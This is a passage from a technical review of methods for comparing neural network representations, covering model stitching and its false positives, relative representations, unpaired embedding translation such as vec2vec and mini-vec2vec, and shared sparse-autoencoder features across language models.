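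Hernandez and colleagues propose two explanations. Networks might keep far more detail about an image in their late layers than people assume, so that a stitching layer can recover what an early layer needs. Or the stitching layer might be "hacking" the receiver, which is their term for producing unrealistic activations that happen to lead to the right answer. They compared the stitched activations with the receiver's normal ones. The stitched activations were usually further from the normal ones than those from a layer trained to match them, but not by enough, or often enough, to conclude that hacking was likely.

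The class-centre argument helps explain the one-way pattern. A late layer has already separated the ten classes, so the stitching layer only has to map each class to one activation that the receiver will classify correctly, however early in the receiver that activation enters. When the stitch starts from an early layer, the classes are not yet separated, and a simple map cannot separate them.

Balogh and Jelasity later found much better evidence of hacking. For each receiver layer, they trained a detector to distinguish the layer's normal activations from abnormal ones. When they trained the stitching layer on the task loss, the detectors could usually separate the hybrid's activations from normal ones almost completely, even though the hybrid's accuracy was excellent. This sometimes happened even when they stitched a layer to itself and started from a stitching layer that changed nothing,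 so the training had moved the activations away from a perfect match.

Matching activations directly at the cut avoided this. Whenever direct matching gave a high similarity score, the detectors classified the activations as normal. Direct matching is a more faithful measure, but it still often fails to identify corresponding layers in two networks that differ only in their random starting weights. When similarity was measured by the hybrid's accuracy, direct matching picked the correct layer 66% of the time in a convolutional network, compared with 35% for training on the task loss. In a small vision transformer with 12 layers, it was correct 12% of the time, compared with 10% for the task loss and about 8% for guessing.

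### Inputs that the sender cannot tell apart

Direct matching can also succeed when the two networks use different cues. Athanasiadis and colleagues attribute this to what the sender ignores. A network that responds only to colour treats a red 7 and a plain red patch as the same input, while a network that reads digits treats them very differently. An ordinary stitching experiment never includes the pair, so it misses this difference.

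Their *invariance-aware* method creates such pairs. For each training photo, they start from an image of random noise and adjust its pixels until the sender's activation at the cut is almost the same as for the photo. They then train the stitching layer on these synthetic images, using the intact receiver's response to them as the target, and test the hybrid on ordinary photos. If the receiver responds to the synthetic image as it does to the photo, the stitching layer learns a useful map. Otherwise, it learns the wrong targets and the hybrid disagrees with the receiver in the test. The target has to come from the receiver because, if it were the correct label, the synthetic images would have almost the same activations and the same labels as the photos, and training on them would be no different from training on the photos.

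Athanasiadis and colleagues tried four senders with one receiver trained on CIFAR-10: the receiver itself, a copy trained from other random weights, a network first trained without labels, and a network trained on photos with added coloured pixels that revealed the class. This last network had learned the pixels and did barely better than chance on normal photos. With ordinary stitching in the deep layers, all four scored as highly similar to the receiver, regardless of the training target. Under the invariance-aware method, similarity fell more steeply from each sender to the next, and for the pixel network it soon dropped to chance.

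In a second test, the coloured pixels appeared only in the photos used to train the stitching layer, not in either network's training data. Ordinary stitching layers learned to use the pixels anyway, although they are supposed to be too simple for this kind of learning. When the researchers reassigned the pixel patterns to the wrong classes, the hybrid's predictions matched the receiver's less often. The invariance-aware method removed most of this effect.

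Ordinary stitching had suggested that networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes designed to cause errors, are similar to networks without that training. The invariance-aware method showed clear differences between the two kinds, and the resistant networks were most similar to one another.

The method may be too strict a test of whether two networks share concepts. Its synthetic images start as noise, and two networks could use the same concept on every real photo yet respond differently to these images. Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and they acknowledge that nobody has an independent standard of similarity to check any of these scores against.

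### How good is the defence of stitching?

Bansal and colleagues anticipated that a stitching layer might learn the task by itself, so they kept the layer simple and checked that untrained senders do badly. They also accepted that the result depends on the task, in exchange for a measure that ignores irrelevant features. If someone appended 1,000 random numbers to every activation, many geometric measures of similarity would drop, but a stitching layer could discard the extra numbers.

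Keeping the stitching layer simple helps less than it seems to, because even a simple layer can easily relabel classes that the sender has already separated, though it can't separate classes that the sender has left mixed together. The class-centre argument needs only a matrix, and Smith and colleagues used the same kind of layer as Bansal and colleagues. When Smith and colleagues added a mild penalty on large weights in the layer, a colour sender still gave a digit receiver at least 99.9% accuracy at every cut.

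The untrained sender is a better safeguard. When Smith and colleagues replaced the colour-only sender with an untrained network, the hybrid still scored 100% on colour patches. Anyone who ran this control would have known to discount the colour-only sender's 100%. The researchers also found that colour survives random layers so well that a linear probe could read it perfectly from an untrained network at every depth they tried.

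However, the control does not detect the problem in the first experiment, where colour and digit agreed. Untrained senders also improved on the digit network's own accuracy in that experiment, but trained colour senders improved on it more. The colour network passes the control because training taught it to separate ten classes, although these were classes of colour.

Another defence is that many of these experiments are not stitching as defined by Bansal and colleagues, who measured the hybrid on the receiver's own task. To rule out leaks, Smith and colleagues trained and tested the stitching layer on a different task in the experiments with colour patches, noise, shifted labels and birdsong. Those results therefore show what a stitching layer can do, but they are not false positives from the standard test.

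This is a fair point, and it means the critics can rely only on the first experiment, where information about shape might have passed through the stitch. The pixel experiments of Athanasiadis and colleagues supply most of the missing evidence. Their receiver was doing its own task on photos it could classify, and a network that relied on planted pixels still scored as highly similar to one that had never learned them.

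So a good stitch in late layers, with a trained sender that clearly beats an untrained one, shows that the sender separates the task's classes in a form that a simple map can pass on. That can be informative. Bansal and colleagues' self-supervised sender, for example, was trained without labels but still separated the classes that the receiver needed. But the stitch does not show that both networks use the same evidence to separate the classes. Almudévar and Ortega conclude that even perfect stitches in both directions establish only that the two layers carry equal information about the task. In their experiments, pairs of layers often stitched well even though the same kind of map could not accurately reconstruct each layer's activations from the other's.

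### What a failed stitch shows

Balogh and Jelasity argue that the task loss is still useful for showing that two networks are dissimilar. Training on the task loss can exploit any trick that works, so if it fails, there may be nothing to exploit. Smith and colleagues disagree, saying that the training may just not have found a good map.

The evidence favours Smith and colleagues, at least for a single failed attempt. When they stitched noise into one network that had given poor results, accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% depending on the stitching layer's random starting weights. Mai and colleagues got only 25.1% accuracy on satellite photos with task-loss training, but a stitching layer trained to match activations at the same cut, followed by a linear probe, reached 49.4%. Matching activations can also fail. Hernandez and colleagues could not get high accuracy from it after 30 passes through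 the data, although task-loss training needed only four.

A stitch can also fail because the sender performs poorly on its own task. With the stylized network as sender and the ImageNet network as receiver, the hybrid never exceeded 49.2%, far below the receiver's 76.1%. But the stylized network had reached only 56.2% on the stylized photos it was trained for, so it probably separated the classes poorly. The failure is therefore weak evidence that it relies on different cues.

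Stitching the sender to itself helps to interpret a failure. When Smith and colleagues used a very strong penalty on the stitching layer's weights, the colour network as sender to the digit network scored near 10% at the last two cuts, which is chance level for ten classes. It also scored about 10% at those cuts when stitched to itself, so the penalty caused the failure. A failure is evidence of a real difference only if the same procedure succeeds on a pair known to match, and if several starting points and training targets all fail on the pair being tested.

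### Tests for a meaningful stitch

A stitching test needs at least an untrained sender as a control and a stitch in each direction, but neither rules out a successful stitch between a colour network and a digit network. The shifted-label experiment suggests another control, which is to retrain the stitching layer with the classes deliberately mismatched. If the mismatched hybrid does as well as the correct one, accuracy on that task cannot show that both networks have the same concepts of the classes.

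Fitting the stitching layer on some classes and testing it on others would also help. A matrix that maps five class centres to their targets may map the other five anywhere, so the hybrid should fail on the new classes unless the two networks arrange the classes in corresponding ways.

Neither control identifies which cue the hybrid uses. That requires inputs on which the cues conflict, which would be easy to make with the coloured digits. After training the stitching layer on images where colour and digit agree, the experimenter could give the hybrid a 7 on the background that used to go with 3. If the hybrid classifies it as 7, shape has reached the receiver, and if it classifies it as 3, colour has. The reassigned pixels in Athanasiadis and colleagues' study work the same way. Such tests require the experimenter to know the rival cues in advance, which is hard when one of them may be an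 unfamiliar abstraction. The invariance-aware method doesn't require this knowledge, because it derives its test images from the sender.

The most demanding test changes one concept at a time. In *Model Alignment Search*, Grant (2025) trained small recurrent networks to read a series of up to 20 symbols and then produce the same number of responses. For each network, he learned a rotation of the activations that puts the information relevant to behaviour in a few dimensions and the rest in others. He then copied the values of only those few dimensions from one network into another. If the first network has counted eight symbols and the second five, the second should now produce eight responses. Grant tested these swaps in both directions and scored each pair of networks by the worse result.

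Ordinary stitching was a much easier test to pass. It worked almost perfectly with a rank-2 matrix, which carries only two independent directions, while the swaps needed about four dimensions. Grant's explanation is that a stitch replaces the receiver's whole activation, so it needs only one workable activation for each answer. It can also draw on parts of the sender's activation that don't affect the sender's own behaviour.

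Grant trained other networks to respond with the count's remainder after division by 4, or with the count rounded to the nearest multiple of 3. In each kind of network he could find and change a single number variable, but the variable did not transfer well when swapped between networks trained on different tasks. The networks all tracked number but encoded it differently, a difference that a shared label would hide. Grant allowed only rotations and changes of scale, so a more flexible map might have translated between the codes.

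But intervention tests also become meaningless when the map is too flexible. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, an unrestricted map can align any algorithm perfectly with any neural network. In its experiments, nonlinear maps gave nearly perfect intervention scores even for untrained networks with random weights, and the maps also worked on new test data. Intervention tests therefore need a limit on the map and a comparison with an untrained network, just as stitching does.

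## Can representations be translated with few or no paired examples?

A stitching layer learns from matched data, either correct labels or pairs of activations that two networks produce for the same photo, so the training can itself create the correspondence between the networks. This is how Smith and colleagues got layers trained on handwriting to sort patches of colour. Without labels or pairs, a translation can rely only on how each network arranges its own inputs, including which lie close together and where they cluster. If the translation works, it shows that the two arrangements already matched. Translation between a colour network and a digit network would fail unless the colours happened to be related to one another as the digits are.

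Some methods cut the matched data to a few hundred examples, and newer ones use none.

### Describing inputs by their similarity to anchors

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*, describe each input by its similarities to a fixed set of reference inputs, called *anchors*. If e(x) is the activation for input x, and a₁ to aₖ are the anchors, the *relative representation* of x is

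r(x) = (cos(e(x), e(a₁)), …, cos(e(x), e(aₖ)))

Here cos is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two activations. It equals their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

A layer with two units might represent three anchor photos as (1, 0) for a cat, (0, 1) for a dog and (4, 3) for a fox. It represents a new photo of a wolf as (3, 4). The fox and wolf vectors both have length 5, so the wolf's similarity is 3/5 = 0.6 to the cat, 4/5 = 0.8 to the dog and (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96 to the fox. The wolf's relative representation is (0.6, 0.8, 0.96).

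Suppose a second network has the same arrangement, rotated anticlockwise by 90 degrees and doubled in size. The cat is at (0, 2), the dog at (−2, 0), the fox at (−6, 8) and the wolf at (−8, 6). The similarities are 12/(10 × 2) = 0.6, 16/(10 × 2) = 0.8 and (48 + 48)/(10 × 10) = 0.96, as before. A stitching layer would have to learn the rotation and the scaling, but the relative representation is the same without any learning.

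Mirror reflections also leave cosine similarity unchanged, but shifts can change it. Moving every point one unit to the right raises the wolf's similarity to the cat from 0.6 to about 0.71. Moschella and colleagues point out that networks commonly centre their activations, which removes most shifts. Stretching one direction more than another also changes the angles, so this method requires a closer match than an affine stitching layer does.

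### Joining networks without training the join

Moschella and colleagues split each network into an encoder, which turns an input into an activation, and a decoder, which turns the activation into an answer. They trained each decoder on relative representations from one encoder, then swapped in a different encoder with no further training.

In one experiment, a decoder trained on English Amazon reviews had to tell positive reviews from negative ones. With its own encoder, it scored 90 out of 100 on F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms. It scored 83 with a Spanish encoder, 78 with a French one and 66 with a Japanese one, although it had never received input in those languages. With ordinary activations instead of relative ones, the same swaps scored between 44 and 54, about as well as guessing.

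Swapping encoders between image networks worked well on easy tasks but much less well on hard ones. With 20 broad categories, a decoder trained on one vision transformer scored 92 with its original encoder and 84 with a smaller transformer's. With ImageNet's 1,000 categories, the score fell from 79 to 48. Almudévar and Ortega found the same pattern in stitching.

Moschella and colleagues also compared FastText and Word2Vec, two older models that give each English word a list of numbers. They used 300 random words as anchors and tested about 20,000 words. A word's closest match in the other model was usually the same word, but only about half of its ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models. For two vision transformers, the relative representations of the same photo had an average cosine similarity of 0.97, yet the correct photo was often not the closest match. A high average similarity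 therefore doesn't guarantee that the representations can be used to tell one input from another.

### Anchors are matched examples

To use a word as an anchor, the experimenter must know which activation it produces in each model, so every anchor is a matched pair. In the review experiment, the anchors were English reviews paired with their machine translations. *Relative Geometry of Neural Forecasters* (2026), which applies the method to networks that predict physical systems, reports that the measured similarity fell to about zero when the anchors did not correspond. Relative representations therefore still require a small number of paired examples.

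Three hundred pairs are not very few, either, because the word models represent each word with 300 numbers, and a linear map could normally fit that many pairs perfectly. The result is still evidence because Moschella and colleagues did not fit a map. They used the pairs as anchors to fix the coordinates, so the agreement on thousands of other words tests a prediction.

The choice of anchors also affects the result. If every anchor is the same photo, all the similarities are equal and the representation carries almost no information. With frozen encoders, accuracy rose steadily as Moschella and colleagues added anchors. Random anchors did about as well as anchors chosen to be spread out, but choosing only from the most common words made matching worse. Later work has tried to use fewer known pairs. *ReLATE* (2026) describes a method that estimates additional anchors from a small set of known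 matches. According to *Representation Alignment from a Few Paired Data via Distilled Optimal Transport* (2026), a few hundred anchors are enough within one kind of data, but matching images to text has so far required many more.

### vec2vec: translation without pairs

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated text embeddings between models without any paired examples. A *text embedding* is a single list of numbers that a model produces for a whole passage, and search engines use it to find passages with similar meanings. Their method, vec2vec, starts with a million passages embedded by one model and a million embedded by another, with no passage in both sets.

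Each model gets an input adapter, a small network that maps its embeddings into a shared space. A common network T processes them there, and an output adapter for each model maps the result back out. With A for input adapters and B for output adapters, the translation from model 1 to model 2 is

F₁ = B₂ ∘ T ∘ A₁

*Adversarial training* supplies part of the training signal. Extra networks called discriminators learn to distinguish translated embeddings from genuine ones, and to detect which model a point in the shared space came from. Training pushes the adapters towards outputs that the discriminators cannot tell apart. The translated embeddings then have the right overall distribution, but individual passages may still be in the wrong places. For example, a translator that swapped passages about cooking with passages about football might still produce a realistic set of embeddings.

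Jha and colleagues therefore added three penalties. *Reconstruction* penalizes any change in an embedding after it is mapped into the shared space and back to its own model. *Cycle consistency* penalizes any change after an embedding is translated into the other model and back. The cooking and football swap could satisfy both, because swapping twice restores the original. The third penalty keeps the dot products between translated embeddings consistent with those in the target model. This penalizes the swap, since cooking and football relate differently to other topics.

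For one pair of models, vec2vec matched 91% of passages correctly. Removing cycle consistency, the dot-product penalty or the discriminators in the shared space reduced this to about zero.

In the main test, Jha and colleagues translated 8,192 new passages at a time and checked whether the closest embedding in the target model belonged to the same passage. Across 20 directions between five models, accuracy ranged from 82% to 100%, and average cosine similarity to the correct embedding ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. Six of those directions are weak evidence, because they connect models built on the same base network, BERT, and matching their embeddings without translation was already at least 99% accurate. The other 14 are much stronger evidence, since accuracy without translation was zero. Accuracy was lowest between e5 and gtr, at 82% one way and 84% the other.

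Translation was less accurate on text less similar to the Wikipedia text used for training. On medical records, accuracy for translation between models with different base networks ranged from 1% to 60%, still far above chance, which is about one in 8,000. For translation between text models and CLIP, the image-and-caption model, accuracy ranged from near zero to 72%.

Training was also unreliable. Only 3 of 15 runs on a pair of unrelated models reached 80% accuracy within a fixed training budget. Jha and colleagues report the best of several runs, but someone with no paired examples would need another way to recognise a good run.

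### mini-vec2vec: matching clusters with a linear map

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) achieves the same result without adversarial training, using a nearly linear method. The method centres each set of embeddings, scales the embeddings to the same length and groups them into 20 clusters. It then matches one model's clusters to the other's by their similarities.

Suppose one model has clusters for recipes, restaurants and football. Recipes and restaurants have a similarity of 0.8, restaurants and football 0.3, and recipes and football 0.1. The other model has three unlabelled clusters. Clusters 2 and 3 have a similarity of 0.8, clusters 1 and 2 have 0.3, and clusters 1 and 3 have 0.1. Only one assignment fits: cluster 1 is football, 2 is restaurants and 3 is recipes. With 20 clusters, a search algorithm looks for the assignment π that maximises

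Σᵢⱼ Sᴬ(i, j) · Sᴮ(π(i), π(j))

where Sᴬ and Sᴮ hold the similarities between clusters in the two models.

The centres of the matched clusters then serve as anchors, so the method creates the pairs that Moschella and colleagues had to supply. Dar repeats the clustering 30 times to average out bad matches. He then uses relative representations to find each passage's 50 nearest neighbours in the other model, pairs the passage with their average, and fits a rotation (possibly with a reflection) to these rough pairs. Repeating the matching and fitting improves the map. The final map is only approximately a rotation because Dar averages successive versions.

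Dar tested the method on the same 20 directions, using 60,000 passages in total. A run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec needed one to seven days on a graphics processor. Accuracy was between 96% and 100%, and the largest gains were on the pairs where vec2vec had done poorly.

| Translation | Accuracy untranslated | vec2vec, average cosine | vec2vec, accuracy | mini-vec2vec, accuracy |
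|---|---|---|---|---|
| granite → gtr | 0% | 0.80 | 99% | 99% |
| stella → gtr | 0% | 0.82 | 100% | 96% |
| gte → gtr | 0% | 0.75 | 91% | 98% |
| gtr → e5 | 0% | 0.83 | 84% | 98% |
| e5 → gtr | 0% | 0.74 | 82% | 96% |
| gte → e5 (same base network) | 100% | 0.87 | 99% | 100% |

Dar's cosine similarities, 0.49 to 0.71, are lower than vec2vec's, even where his accuracy is higher. He explains that his method subtracts the model's average embedding before measuring, and that this average makes up a large part of every embedding. Because this shared part inflates the cosine between any two texts, accuracy is the better measure. The inflation probably explains why vec2vec's translations from CLIP to gte had an average cosine of 0.75 but matched almost no passages correctly.

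The simpler map also makes the evidence stronger. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that a flexible nonlinear method can make it hard to tell whether two models already shared a structure or the method imposed it. A rotation keeps the distances between embeddings the same, so these five models must have already placed the passages in nearly the same pattern.

### Translations that fit the pattern but are wrong

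Matching by pattern alone fails if the pattern has a symmetry. If recipes and restaurants were equally similar to football in the example above, the pattern would not show which was which. *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under its assumptions, unpaired data determine the correct translation only if the data have no such symmetry. The last layers of a well-trained classifier would be hard to translate without pairs, because their class centres are so evenly arranged that the pattern does little to distinguish them.

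Exact symmetries are rare because any small irregularity breaks them, but near-symmetries still cause trouble. Syrota and colleagues aligned image models trained on photos of faces, and their method failed in 7 of 35 runs, each time by matching faces to their mirror images. Flipping all the photos barely changes how similar they are to one another, so the wrong translation fitted the evidence nearly as well as the right one. Quine's translator had the same difficulty with "gavagai", but these experimenters could check which translation was right.

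Syrota and colleagues also show how much the success with text may depend on similar training. The text models were trained with objectives that place embeddings on a sphere. If two such models agree on how similar texts are to each other, a rotation can translate between their embeddings. Other training objectives don't necessarily allow this. Syrota and colleagues tested pairs of networks that compress small photos of clothing into short codes. The best earlier unpaired method matched 66% to 71% of photos when both networks had been trained with the same assumption about how the codes should be distributed, but only 6.5% when the assumptions differed. In the second case, even a rotation fitted to the true pairs matched only 7%.

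The networks still shared a structure, but it did not show up in ordinary distances between codes. When Syrota and colleagues instead measured distance by how much the decoded picture changes between one code and another, they matched 87% of the photos. A failed rotation, like a failed stitch, is therefore weak evidence that two networks differ.

### From matching texts to sharing concepts

A match found without paired examples can still come from the training text, though not from labels. Embedding models learn from large collections of writing in which recipes appear near restaurants more often than near football. Two models could learn the same pattern from that writing, whether or not it reflects the world or the way people think. Jha and colleagues limit their conjecture to networks trained with the same objective and the same kind of data. A stricter test would use models trained on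 very different collections of text.

*Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla, 2026) applied the same technique, mini-vec2vec, to brain scans of eight people who had each looked at thousands of photos. The researchers trained a separate encoder to turn each person's scans into embeddings, then translated between people without using any photo that two of them had both seen. For 515 new photos, the translation picked the right one 78% of the time. Maps from four AI models to the brain embeddings did worse, even though the researchers fitted them with paired examples. The best map restricted to a rotation-like form picked the right photo 29% of the time, and the best unrestricted linear map 51%. By this measure, people's brain embeddings resembled one another more than the models' embeddings resembled them. However, all eight encoders had the same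 architecture and training objective, which may account for some of the agreement between people.

Matching passages is also a coarse test of shared concepts. A passage about diamonds is easy to pick out from thousands of unrelated ones by topic alone. But an overseer may need to distinguish "the diamond is in the vault" from "the diamond is no longer in the vault", and the standard test seldom includes two passages that similar.

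Jha and colleagues came closer to testing individual concepts in one experiment, part of a study of whether stolen embeddings could expose private documents. They compared translated embeddings with the target model's embeddings of topic names and disease descriptions. Translation preserved broad topics but lost most of the finer medical distinctions. For tweet embeddings translated between models with different base networks, the nearest of 19 topics was correct 24% to 37% of the time, about as often as within a single model without translation. For medical records, at least one correct disease was among the ten nearest in only 9% to 36% of cases, compared with 76% to 100% within a single model.

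Even a perfect translation of this kind would cover only a model's final summary of a passage. The concepts behind a decision may appear only in earlier layers, so other researchers look for shared features and activation spaces inside language models.

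## Do different language models learn the same features?

A language model contains far more to compare than the embeddings that vec2vec translates. It processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and every layer computes an activation for every token as the model works to predict the next one. To compare two models concept by concept, researchers first have to split these activations into features.

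### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. One common explanation is that the model stores more features than it has units by representing them as overlapping directions. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network meant to recover those directions. It learns thousands of them, usually many more than the layer has units, and represents each activation as a sum of only a few.

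For an activation x, the first half of the SAE computes a strength fᵢ for every feature, and the second half adds up the features' directions dᵢ in those amounts:

f(x) = σ(xW + c)

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

The function σ sets most of the strengths to zero, for example by keeping only the 32 largest. Training adjusts W, c, b and the directions to bring the rebuilt activation x̂ as close as possible to x.

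Suppose a layer has two units and an SAE's dictionary has three directions: (1, 0) for animals, (0, 1) for snow and (0.6, 0.8) for huskies. The activation (3, 4) can be written as 3 × animal + 4 × snow or as 5 × husky. If the SAE may use only one feature, it has to use the husky one. Another SAE with no husky direction can describe the same activation exactly using the animal and snow features, so the activation alone doesn't show whether the model has a husky feature.

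### Mismatches that come from the tool

SAEs store their features in an arbitrary order, so comparing two dictionaries requires matching their features. When both dictionaries describe the same activation space, researchers can compare the features' directions by cosine similarity. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) lists three ways to count matches above a cut-off such as 0.7. A one-way count includes every feature in dictionary A that has a close enough partner in B, so "dog" and "puppy" in A may both match "dog" in B. A mutual count requires each feature to be the other's best match, so "dog" and "puppy" can't both count. A greedy count pairs the most similar features first and uses each feature only once.

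Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of the same small language model, Pythia 160M, with the same data in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed. They then matched the two sets of features using an algorithm that finds the best overall one-to-one pairing. Each SAE had 32,768 features, and just 42% of them had a counterpart in the other. For a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of a typical SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight.

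Some of the unmatched features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description was a good predictor of where it would be active. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to single characters inside longer words.

The overlap also depends on how the SAEs are trained. It fell as the dictionary grew, rose with longer training, and was higher for an older type of SAE. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up activations in a useful way but doesn't give a full list of the features that the model really uses.

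If two language models share 42% of their SAE features, they could match as closely as two SAEs trained on the same model. SAEs can also produce false matches. Google DeepMind used the same random starting point for every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection, and Paulo and Belrose suspect that another study's success in matching features between neighbouring layers depended on this.

### Moving features within a model family

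One way around the problem is to transfer features from one model to another instead of learning a separate dictionary for each. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, did this between a smaller and a larger model of the same family, using a pair of affine maps, one in each direction. They trained each map to match the receiving model's activations at the layer where the models are joined, and to undo the other map.

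They first ran the joined models as language models. The table shows the average loss per token, which is lower when a model gives the correct next token a higher probability.

| Pair | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller → larger | Larger → smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

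Chen and colleagues call this close to the intact models' performance and say the weaker model limits the result. That seems generous, since five of the six hybrids are clearly worse than both models they are made from. But the hybrids still predict text, even though the maps had no training on that task.

Affine maps can transfer a whole SAE from a small model to a large one. One maps the large model's activation into the small model's space, applies the small model's SAE and maps the result back. Because both maps are affine, these three steps are equivalent to a new SAE for the large model. Without further training, the transferred SAE works poorly. In the Gemma pair, it leaves 42% of the variation in the activations unexplained, compared with 21% for the original SAE. In the other two pairs, the unexplained share roughly tripled or more. One cause is that the transferred SAE can detect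 only as many independent directions as the small model has units.

The transferred SAE is still a good starting point for training. In the Pythia pair, an SAE that started from the transferred weights needed 30% to 50% less computation to explain about 90% of the variation than one that started from random weights, even counting the computation for the map. Its features also changed direction less during training, so many of them had started near their final directions.

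Linear probes transferred better. Across eight classification tasks, a probe trained on Pythia 70M was about as accurate on the larger model's translated activations as a probe trained on the larger model itself. Probes that used only a few SAE features did less well, particularly at recognising programming languages and human languages, until the researchers retrained them on the larger model.

Chen and colleagues also transferred *steering vectors*, directions that an experimenter adds to a model's activations to change its output. Their vectors made the model answer English prompts in another language. Gemma 2 2B answered in German 81% of the time with its own German vector and 79% of the time with one transferred from the 9B model. The corresponding figures were 83% and 77% for French, but 72% and 6% for Hungarian and 50% and 0% for Latvian.

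Transfer worked better for languages that are common in web text. The researchers fitted the maps on mostly English web text, which may have contained too few Hungarian examples to fit them well for Hungarian. The failure on Hungarian is therefore weak evidence that the two models represent the language differently.

### One adapter pair per model

Each of these maps runs one way between two models, so linking ten models to one another would take 90 maps. In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) instead connect each model to a common space, so ten models need ten pairs of adapters. They call the system the Universal Activation Bus.

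For each model, a linear encoder adapter maps activations from the middle layer towards the common space, and a linear decoder adapter maps them back. Two small nonlinear networks, which all the models share, sit between the adapters. If Eₘ stands for the whole path from model m into the common space and Dₙ for the path from there into model n, then

translated activation = Dₙ(Eₘ(h))

Kim and colleagues trained the system on four models, each from a different developer: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Falcon3-3B. They used about 1.4 million positions in web pages, instructions, code and mathematics problems. The models divide text into tokens differently, so the researchers kept only positions where a token ends in all four. The training rewards three things: recovering a model's own activation, predicting the other models' activations for the same text, and placing activations for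 the same text close together in the common space while keeping those for different texts apart.

They then froze everything and added a fifth model, OLMo-2-7B, by training only its adapters. They trained these on unlabelled texts, using the average position that the first four models gave each text as the target. Training on 10,000 positions worked nearly as well as training on 100,000.

To test the result, the researchers took one model's position for a new text and found the closest of 3,600 positions from another model. Between OLMo and the other models, the closest position belonged to the same text more than 99.5% of the time. On a set of texts unlike the training data, with 400 similar texts on each of nine themes, the match rate fell to 61–69%, though the right text was among the ten closest about 80% of the time. Converting OLMo's activations to the common space and back preserved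 73% of their variation, compared with more than 95% for the original four models. OLMo's activations contain 4,096 numbers, while positions in the common space contain only 3,072.

Kim and colleagues also used the nine themes to test shared probes, training one linear probe per theme on the four original models together and applying it unchanged to OLMo. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The shared probes averaged 0.966 on the original models and 0.959 on OLMo. On the original models, they did slightly better than probes trained separately for each model.

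Some of these tests were easy. The positive examples for toxicity are toxic online comments and the negative ones are news articles, so the probe could get its perfect score by distinguishing comments from news. The tests for mathematics, science and factual questions also compare texts from different datasets. The tests for refusal, sentiment, emotion and bias are better because the positive and negative examples in each come from the same dataset. The probes' scores on OLMo for these four were 0.970, 0.968, 0.863 and 0.853. The average is about 0.91, which is still strong for probes that used no labelled examples from OLMo.

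A single SAE also worked for all five models. It has 32,768 features, of which 32 are active at a time. Kim and colleagues measured agreement between two models by dividing the number of features active in both by the number active in either. Agreement was between 0.59 and 0.61 for every pair, including the pairs with OLMo, which was not used to train the SAE. This means that two models share about 24 of their 32 active features, whereas random choices would give almost none in common. The shared features include one for number words and one for nationalities, but the researchers picked these examples from the features with the highest agreement.

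The agreement comes partly from the training, which had already pushed the models' activations for the same text closer together. The shared SAE also loses information. Replacing a model's activations with the shared SAE's reconstructions raised the model's prediction loss two to six times as much as using reconstructions from an SAE trained for that model alone.

Finally, they passed a translated activation to another model's upper layers. The hybrid predicted the same next token as the receiver 72% to 88% of the time, while the two intact models predicted the same token only 59% to 67% of the time. When they passed Llama's activation to Qwen, the hybrid identified itself as Qwen. This is an easier test than ordinary stitching, because they replaced only the last token's activation and kept the receiver's own activations for the rest of the text.

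All of these results come from models that had passed a screening test. Kim and colleagues first fitted a linear map from each candidate model's activations to those of Llama-3.2-3B. They then checked how often the mapped activation was closer to the correct Llama activation than to any other in a set of 4,096, and kept the models that scored above 50%.

| Candidate | Correct matches | Decision |
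|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 99.6% | kept |
| Falcon3-3B | 99.3% | kept |
| OLMo-2-7B | 98.9% | kept |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.6% | kept |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 4.7% | rejected |
| Mistral-7B | 2.6% | rejected |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.7% | rejected |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.0% | rejected |
| Apertus-8B | 0.1% | rejected |

No candidate scored between 5% and 90%, and using Qwen instead of Llama as the reference gave the same split. More than half of the candidates failed. The researchers later connected ten more models, but all ten came from the same families as the original four.

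### One dictionary for four models

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained a single SAE on four models of about a billion parameters each, without an intermediate common space. Three of the models belong to families that had passed the screening (Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2), and the fourth is a Gemma 3 model, whose family had failed it.

Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but a given feature number, such as 500, is meant to be the same feature in all of them. During training, the SAE scales the feature strengths from the four models so that no model dominates, adds them up, and keeps the same top features for all four. In half of the training steps, it instead picks the features from one randomly chosen model, which prepares it to work when only one model is running. Each decoder also has to rebuild its own model's activation from the other models' feature strengths.

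With each model running alone, the shared SAE explained 96.6% as much variation as four dedicated SAEs did. Most features were in use about equally often in all four models, so the dictionary was not just four separate dictionaries combined. When the SAE selected 128 features for each model separately on the same piece of text, about 59 were common to all four sets. Feature strengths correlated across models 1.8 times as strongly as they did for separately trained SAEs whose features were matched afterwards.

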